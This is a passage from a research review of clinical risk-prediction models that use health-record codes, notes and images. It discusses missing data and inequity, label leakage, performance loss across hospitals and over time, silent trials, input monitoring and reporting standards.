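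The revised figures are more reliable. The conference version excluded patients with multiple admissions, which is hard to reconcile with predicting readmission. Its overall AUROC and AUPRC for readmission and intensive care also match its scores for patients with all four modalities to four decimal places, so the overall results may cover only patients with complete data.

The next table gives the revised results for each pattern. The outcome rates come from all 20,000 patients and the AUROCs from 4,000 test patients.

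| Data available | Patients | Readmitted | Later intensive care | AUROC, readmission | AUROC, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% | 0.723 | 0.769 |
| Structured, radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.820 | 0.885 |
| Structured, discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.665 | 0.788 |
| Structured, summary, report | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% | 0.809 | 0.885 |
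| Structured, X-ray | 5 | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Structured, X-ray, report | 69 | 11.6% | 1.4% | 0.250 | – |
| Structured, X-ray, summary | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| All four | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% | 0.822 | 0.895 |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 13.7% | 3.4% | 0.773 | 0.868 |

Leaving aside the tiny groups, patients with all four modalities had the highest rates of both outcomes, but more data didn't always mean higher risk. Patients with structured data alone were readmitted more often than those who also had a radiology report. Ranking these 20,000 patients only by which modalities they had would give an AUROC of about 0.55 for readmission, which is little better than chance, and 0.64 for intensive care.

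The AUROC was lower with a discharge summary and structured data (0.665) than with structured data alone (0.723). This doesn't show that the summaries did harm, because the two scores come from different patients as well as different data. The AUROC of 0.250 comes from only 16 test patients.

Liang and colleagues also added the components one at a time. For readmission, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.735 with the pattern-aware network, to 0.758 with reconstruction and to 0.773 with the rectifier and a final calibration step. The rectifier adds the same amount to the risk of every patient with a given pattern, so it improves the AUROC only by changing how patients with different patterns rank against each other. That ranking could be misleading in a hospital where the patterns arise for other reasons.

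Some gaps in this dataset have little to do with clinicians. The X-ray collection covers only patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, so a missing X-ray may mean only that the patient came in another year. The framework also accepts notes dated up to 24 hours after discharge, so a hospital couldn't always make the same predictions when the patient leaves, because some of the notes may not have been written yet.

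### Less care, thinner records

In *Mining for equitable health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2023) studied gaps that come from poor access to care. They simulated different amounts of missing data in real EHRs to imitate different levels of access, then measured how well models predicted disease. Emily Getzen and Qi Long explain in an interview in Penn LDI's *New APHA Book Warns Social Systems Are Driving Deepening Health Inequities* that models trained on incomplete records did poorly for patients with less access, and that the missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for white patients. The disparities were strong for predictions of future hypertension and diabetes diagnoses.

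Getzen and Long's simulation removed related entries together, because a record that lacks a patient's diabetes diagnosis usually lacks their insulin too. Suppose a patient's record should contain a diabetes code, an insulin prescription and a high glucose result. If a test deletes each entry independently with a probability of 50%, 87.5% of such patients keep at least one. If it deletes all three together with the same probability, only half do. Getzen and Long say that existing methods underestimate the harm to fairness.

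*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) measured access directly instead of simulating it, using surveys and EHRs from 134,513 All of Us participants. More than half had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the past year. For 29 of 37 conditions, these participants were more likely than the others to report a diagnosis that their EHR lacked. Among participants who reported hypertension, the diagnosis was missing from the EHRs of 47% of those with access problems and 41% of those without.

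The difference is small compared with the number of diagnoses missing for everyone. Participants with poor access reported an average of 2.0 diagnoses that were missing from their EHR, compared with 1.7 for the others, and they also tended to report more conditions. After adjusting for the condition, Zink and colleagues found that poor access lowered the chance of a matching EHR entry by only about 1 percentage point, or 2 points when they searched only the previous year.

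A model trained on EHR data to predict new type 2 diabetes within two years identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those with cost problems and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups, so comparing AUROC alone would not have revealed the gap.

The published confidence interval for delayed care, 56.3 to 57.7%, understates the uncertainty about the size of the gap. Only about 310 of the 52,046 participants (0.6%) developed diabetes. If 110 of them had delayed care, chance alone could move the 57% figure by about 9 percentage points either way. The outcome also came from the EHR, so people with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy.

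A record can be thin because the patient has poor access to care, or because another health system holds part of it. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* cites studies in which a single EHR system captured less than 30% of patients' healthcare information. Ruth's diabetes is missing from her record because a clinic in another network manages it. Excluding patients with thin records can change the racial and ethnic makeup of a dataset, which *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, by Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, examines.

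### Ethnicity, deprivation and the doctor's practice

Poorer patients don't always have fewer codes. In *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records*, Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2023) studied 3.1 million general practice patients in England newly diagnosed with a long-term condition between 2015 and 2019. They counted how often practices entered further codes for the condition in the first and second years after diagnosis.

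People in more deprived areas had more repeat codes. The association weakened after the researchers adjusted for the number of consultations, which suggests that more frequent visits explained part of it. For conditions outside a national payment scheme, patients from ethnic minorities generally had fewer repeat codes than white patients. For conditions in the scheme, they had fewer in the first year but more in the second.

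The scheme, which pays practices for meeting targets in the care of certain diseases, was associated with a larger difference. Conditions in the scheme averaged 1.03 repeat codes per year, compared with 0.32 for other conditions. Practices also varied widely in ways that their patients' characteristics didn't explain. Practices that often repeated codes for conditions in the scheme also tended to do so for other conditions (correlation 0.88).

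The predictions of a model that counts repeat codes could therefore reflect a practice's coding habits rather than the severity of a disease. Beaney and colleagues started with patients who already had a code, so their results don't show which groups are more likely to have a diagnosis missing altogether. They also couldn't tell how much of the variation came from coding quality and how much from patients' use of care.

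One response is to give the model the characteristics associated with how often codes are recorded. Beaney, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction*, added gender, ethnicity, deprivation and calendar year to a network that reads sequences of codes. Among 6.3 million patients, this network scored best at predicting death, use of health care and new diagnoses, but only by a small margin. Better average scores don't establish that the added information corrected for unequal coding.

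### Does free text narrow or widen the gaps?

No published study appears to have measured whether adding clinical notes to codes narrows the difference in model performance between patients with good and poor access to care. Notes could narrow it if clinicians write down conditions that never receive a code. They could also widen it, because people who see clinicians less often have fewer notes as well as fewer codes. Zink and colleagues cite a primary care study in which notes often omitted problems that patients had raised.

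The closest evidence comes from patients' survey answers. When Zink and colleagues added self-reported conditions to their diabetes model, it identified 69.4% of new cases among people with cost problems, up from 58.2%, and the gaps between the groups shrank greatly or disappeared. Adding only whether a person had standard care helped much less. But everyone surveyed gets the same questions, including people who rarely see a doctor, so clinical notes might not have the same effect.

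*Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes* (Koo, 2026) tested whether faulty text harms some racial groups more than others. Koo gave two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the discharge summaries of 8,000 MIMIC-IV patients and had them predict ten diagnoses for each patient's next visit. To create the faulty text, Koo removed 20 to 30% of laboratory values, duplicated earlier notes, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or introduced scanning errors.

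None of these faults had much effect. With clean notes, Gemini's ten predictions included 47.9% of the actual diagnoses on average, and with each kind of damage this share stayed between 47.8% and 48.1%. Within each racial group, this share varied by less than 2 percentage points across the clean and damaged notes.

Estimates were less certain for smaller groups, with relative confidence intervals about five times as wide for Asian patients as for white patients. Sample size alone explains this. The study had about 24 times as many white patients (5,742) as Asian patients (240), and an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The wider intervals therefore aren't evidence that faulty notes harm smaller groups more. Koo also didn't compare models with and without notes or remove whole notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether text helps patients whose codes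 are missing.

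## What changes when a model moves from a research dataset to a working hospital?

A research dataset holds finished records, but a model in a working hospital has to predict from records that staff are still filling in. Another hospital, or the same hospital a few years later, may also record the same illness differently. Both problems can make codes and notes look more useful in a study than they are on a ward.

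### Codes that arrive after the prediction

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well models could predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. They used 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0% ended in death. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and two models made of decision trees reached 0.971 and 0.973. These scores are higher than those of published models that used many more kinds of input from the same database.

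Some of the codes with the largest weights explain the result. The last column of the table shows how each code changes the predicted risk of death for a patient whose risk would otherwise be 2%.

| Code | Odds of death multiplied by | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 82% |
| Brain death | 113 | 70% |
| Palliative care | 98 | 67% |

No model could use these codes during the stay, because coders finalize them afterwards. Deleting the codes for obviously fatal conditions wouldn't solve the problem, because one of the tree models also relied on the code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, which would make the code a sign of survival.

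They also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. Ninety-two predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of those (40%) used that admission's codes as inputs, even though the documentation for both databases warns against it.

The review doesn't show how much the codes inflated each study's results, and a model with many other inputs may have relied on them only slightly. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on codes that clinicians would have had in time, so it is unclear how much of the 0.976 comes from leakage.

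### Which codes can a model use?

US hospitals mark each code to show whether the patient already had the condition on admission. Keeping only the codes marked as present can still leave in diagnoses that nobody knew about at the time, because coders add the mark after they assign the codes, and it reflects when the disease began, not when someone diagnosed it. Ruth had heart failure when she arrived, but her physician thought she had pneumonia. If a coder later corrected her record, the heart failure code would correctly be marked as present on admission, although nobody knew about the condition that day.

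Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by storage time, which is when an entry reached the EHR. Developers can also use codes from earlier admissions if the hospital is no longer revising them in a dispute with an insurer. These codes can identify long-standing diabetes but not a new illness. Developers can also use the problem list, which is clinicians' running list of a patient's conditions, if each entry has a timestamp. MIMIC has neither timestamps for its codes nor a problem list.

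In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this approach with 236,906 intensive-care stays at a Massachusetts health system. They dated each stay's diagnosis codes to discharge, so the model could not read them earlier, and gave the model problem-list entries from before the admission as history.

A model that leaves out untimed codes can still have leakage. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) excluded these codes from a model that uses the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death. They then discovered that an earlier version of the model had received the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends.

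### Discharge summaries and progress notes

A discharge summary can be a fair input for predicting what happens after the patient leaves, if the physician has finished it by then. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) describes a strict rule for predicting death within 90 days. The prediction time is when the patient leaves or when the summary becomes available, whichever is later.

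Discharge summaries are written too late to help predict death during a hospital stay. *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (2020) found that discharge summaries were the most useful notes for predicting readmission, while nursing notes were the most useful for predicting death. Nursing notes can also be used to predict readmission when the summary is late. In *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length* (2023), the first nursing notes of a stay predicted readmission about as well as the last ones, with an AUROC above 0.7, although discharge notes did better.

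Public datasets contain few admission notes, so some researchers make their own from discharge summaries. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) describes 48,745 notes made by keeping only the sections that cover facts known at admission, such as the chief complaint and medical history. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses the same method. Doctors approved the choice of sections, but clinicians wrote those sections at the end of the stay. A physician who has learned that a patient has heart failure may mention swollen ankles in the history, even if the admission note described only a cough.

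Notes with correct timestamps can still reveal the outcome. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), Cho, Sutari and colleagues predicted which patients would go home the day after spine surgery. Progress notes often mention discharge plans, so the team masked words such as "discharge" and "overnight" before training. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) also argues for checking the wording of notes as well as their dates.

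A plan that a physician has already written down isn't strictly leakage, because a model in live use would also have access to it. The objection is that the prediction would repeat what physicians had already decided.

The way Cho and colleagues selected notes may have caused a more serious leak. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they kept notes up to two days before discharge. A note from the third day after surgery therefore shows that the patient did not go home on the first day, no matter which words the researchers mask.

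In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) describe a similar mistake as common. Developers cut off the records of patients with sepsis when the sepsis begins, but keep the whole stay for everyone else. Using the same cutoff time for every patient avoids both leaks.

### A benchmark with labels from other admissions

Outcome labels can also come from the wrong time. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark for predicting eight diagnoses, including pneumonia and fractures, from structured data and 29,083 chest X-rays of 10,479 patients.

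Bui and colleagues traced the labels back to MIMIC-IV and found that each patient's labels came from a single admission and had been copied to all of that patient's X-rays. Of the X-rays, 36.0% had labels from their own admission, 31.9% from an earlier one and 32.0% from a later one. A copied label can still be correct, because some diseases persist. When they applied the same labeling rule to each X-ray's own admission, at least one label changed for 36.8% of the X-rays.

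The structured data were also the same on all of a patient's X-rays and different for almost every patient, so they worked like an identity number. About 77% of the test X-rays came from patients who also appeared in the data used to develop the models. A lookup table that returned the label from the matching structured data had an F2 score of 0.717, almost as high as the best model's 0.737. F2 combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

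| Input | F2, all test X-rays | F2, patients not seen in development |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.737 | 0.322 |
| Structured data and X-ray | 0.457 | 0.334 |
| X-ray | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| None (predict every disease for everyone) | 0.282 | 0.335 |

On the full test set, adding X-rays seemed to make performance much worse. For new patients, the three kinds of model performed about equally, and none did better than predicting every disease for everyone. The leak therefore created a large false difference between models with one modality and models with two. The same mistake in a dataset of codes and notes could make the notes look useless.

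When Bui and colleagues corrected the labels and kept each patient's X-rays together, the diagnoses already on record at the time of the X-ray predicted better than the trivial rule. Adding X-rays to that history did not significantly improve the F2 score.

### Moving to another hospital

Lasko and colleagues argue that developers should normally expect a model to do worse at a new site. A model learns from what staff recorded, which depends on local habits as well as disease. Two hospitals may assign different standard codes to the same blood test, so a model trained at one would miss the result at the other. Guo and colleagues compared Toronto and Stanford and found that diagnosis coding can differ widely even when test results are similar.

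Moving to other hospitals reduced the performance of Uddin and colleagues' corrected model more than the passage of time did. They trained it on patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2016. Its AUROC was still 0.896 for patients at the same hospital from 2020 to 2022, but it was 0.809 at 205 other US hospitals, where the predicted risks also needed recalibration.

Models that read clinical notes can still perform worse at a new hospital. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, studied models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at three German hospitals. The models used laboratory results, past diagnoses and medical terms from clinical notes. When the researchers tested models trained at one hospital on patients from another, the average AUROC at discharge fell from 0.942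 to 0.863. They didn't test the models without notes, so the notes may have made the drop smaller or larger.

Text can help when hospitals use different codes for the same thing. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding*, replaced each hospital's codes for tests, drugs and infusions with their written descriptions. A language model converts similar descriptions into similar numbers, so the prediction model can recognize a glucose test whichever code a hospital uses.

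One version of the model that used descriptions predicted death with an AUPRC of 0.267 after a move from MIMIC-III to a database covering many US hospitals, compared with 0.233 for a model that used codes. Without the move, the scores were 0.252 and 0.240, so the advantage of descriptions was larger after the move. In the opposite direction, the advantage shrank from 0.087 to 0.072. The evidence that descriptions make a model easier to move is therefore mixed, and the experiment didn't include diagnosis codes among the inputs.

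### Changes over time

In October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD. Unspecified congestive heart failure, previously coded as 428.0, became part of I50.9. If a model had an input column for 428.0, that column would be 0 for every new patient unless someone translated the codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that models for heart failure and stroke performed significantly differently before and after the switch.

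A new note template can have a similar effect. If the template prints a list of ten diseases with "no" in front of each, a model that counts words will find all ten in every patient's notes, and its predicted risks will change even though the patients haven't.

Gradual changes are harder to notice. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) took models that use both structured data and notes, and applied them to records from later years. The table gives the results for sepsis at one of two German hospitals.

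| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.956 |
| Patients who triggered an alert | 11.9% | 17.2% |

The model's ranking of patients hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, but alerts became 45% more common even though sepsis did not. Even if every patient with sepsis triggered an alert, at most 14% of alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think alerts probably increased because records had grown longer and contained more observations. AI scribes, which tend to produce fuller notes, could increase alerts in the same way.

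Calibration also drifted for sepsis and delirium, but not for acute kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because they took the labels for sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which change with coding policy, and the labels for kidney injury from laboratory criteria, which are more stable. The balance of benefits and harms from acting on the alerts did not change significantly between years.

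### The live feed and the research copy

A live model receives different data from the data researchers later download, even at the same hospital and in the same year. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect at the University of Michigan, using a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients can catch in hospital, from structured data. The team ran the model every day for almost a year without showing clinicians the scores, then ran it again on the same patients' records from the research database.

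| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–2021 | Live feed | 0.767 |
| 2020–2021 | Research database | 0.783 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 overall. The change of year raised it by 0.005, and the switch from the research database to the live feed lowered it by 0.016. Neither difference is statistically significant, because only 188 of the 26,864 live hospital stays involved the infection.

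In a direct comparison, 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed between the live and research data at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient days. Differences in drug history affected performance most. In the first half of the study, replacing the live drug history with the research version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

The live system also failed to produce scores on 10 of 356 days. A fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers delayed some of the data between December and February. For 46 patient stays, the highest live score differed from the highest research score by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 41 of those stays included many days when the system had failed.

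### Live tests of models that read notes

Few studies have tested models that combine structured data with notes in live hospital use. At the three German hospitals, Sun and colleagues compared live performance with earlier results from stored records. Averaged over the three conditions, the AUROC on the day of admission was 0.831 live and 0.830 on stored records, and at discharge it was 0.942 and 0.948. The admission figures matter more, because a prediction at discharge comes too late to prevent a complication during the stay. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the company that developed the models.

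The results may have stayed steady partly because the researchers had added incomplete copies of past patients' records to the training data to prepare the models for unfinished records. This method is similar to modality dropout.

The clearest evidence that notes help on live patients comes from Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. Their system predicts sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego:

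1. A model that reads structured data gives the patient a score between 0 and 1.
2. Above 0.75, the system raises an alarm without consulting the notes. Below 0.5, it does nothing.
3. Between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it.
4. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

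Over six weeks and 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis, the system identified 70.8% of the cases. The structured model alone, with a cutoff of 0.6, identified the same share, but adding the notes raised the proportion of alarms that were correct from 25.1% to 58.2%. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean about 4 false alarms a day instead of 16.

This improves accuracy but not robustness to bad structured data. If missing results pushed the score of a patient with sepsis below 0.5, the system would not read the notes. A false result that pushed a healthy patient's score above 0.75 would cause an alarm even if the notes contradicted it. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that live notes may be incomplete, but they don't report separate results for patients with few or no notes.

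A model can also perform worse in live use than on stored records. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads notes to find side effects of cancer treatment. It performed worse during three months of live use on 884 notes than it had on stored records. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients.

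### Running a silent trial

*AI as an intervention* explains that in a silent trial, a model runs on live data but doesn't influence care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a London children's hospital. For six months, the system predicted how long each new heart patient would stay and stored the result where clinicians couldn't see it. The researchers then compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions, month by month.

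The trial should use the same software connections as the finished system. Albu and colleagues explain that a new laboratory result or a timer usually triggers a live prediction, and that the hospital must then extract and prepare the data exactly as the developers did for training. They advise against elaborate corrections to the training data that the hospital can't reproduce live.

As the Michigan results show, a year of live data may be too little to detect a small loss of AUROC when the outcome is rare. Comparing each live input with its later version in the research dataset can reveal a faulty connection within days, because the comparison doesn't require any outcomes.

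A silent trial can't show whether a model helps patients. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports that a model that predicts death in hospital stayed accurate during a silent period, but cautions that the model's effect on care remains unknown.

### Monitoring the inputs

After the trial, a hospital can count how often each input is missing. Suppose the model makes predictions for 100 patients a day, and 20% of them normally have no note yet. On most days, the number without a note would vary by chance between about 12 and 28.

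If one ward's notes stop arriving, the expected number of patients without a note across the hospital rises only from 20 to 28, which could be mistaken for normal daily variation. On that ward, all ten patients lack a note instead of the usual two, which would almost never happen by chance. The hospital should therefore monitor each ward separately.

Diagnosis codes need a different check, because a missing code looks like the absence of a disease. A hospital can track the average number of codes per patient and the share of patients with each common code. A sudden fall in diabetes codes is more likely to come from a software fault than from a real fall in diabetes. The alert rate is also worth tracking, because it changed much more than the AUROC in the German sepsis example.

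### Fallback models and withheld predictions

When notes are unavailable, the hospital can switch to a fallback model that needs only structured data. Developers can still use past patients' notes to train this model through knowledge distillation. The fallback needs its own cutoff because the main model's cutoff may flag a different number of patients when applied to the fallback's predictions. Both models should go through the silent trial together.

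Sometimes no fallback is good enough, and the system should withhold its prediction. One possible rule is to calculate the risk for every plausible value of the missing input and show a result only if they all lead to the same decision. Suppose a connection fails and the invented model for the risk of death no longer receives data on whether patients have heart failure. The hospital arranges a follow-up visit when the risk is above 20%.

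| Other diseases on record | Risk without heart failure | Risk with heart failure | Show a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 7.6% | Yes, no visit needed |
| Diabetes | 3.9% | 15% | Yes, no visit needed |
| Kidney disease | 5.7% | 21% | No |
| Diabetes and kidney disease | 12% | 38% | No |

For the last two patients, the screen should show that the prediction is unavailable and why, so that a clinician can check for heart failure. A clinician could mistake a blank space for a low risk. The rule works only for gaps the software can detect, so it wouldn't have helped Ruth, whose missing codes were ordinary zeros.

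### Reporting and regulation

Ramadan and colleagues want every prediction study to briefly state where each type of input comes from and when it becomes available, so that leakage is easier to spot. *TRIAGE* recommends two reporting guidelines for trials of AI systems, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, which cover the design of the trial and how the system fits into care.

In the United States, a silent trial typically qualifies for faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The ethics board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device under federal rules, which would add requirements. The board also requires researchers to check for bias across groups of patients. Before the system can influence care, the researchers must document how it responds to deliberately difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.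 For a model that reads codes and notes, a comparable test would remove or falsify either the codes or the notes.

The later stages have less guidance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review published in July 2026, cites a finding that no formal guidance exists for silent trials in health care. It also found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.
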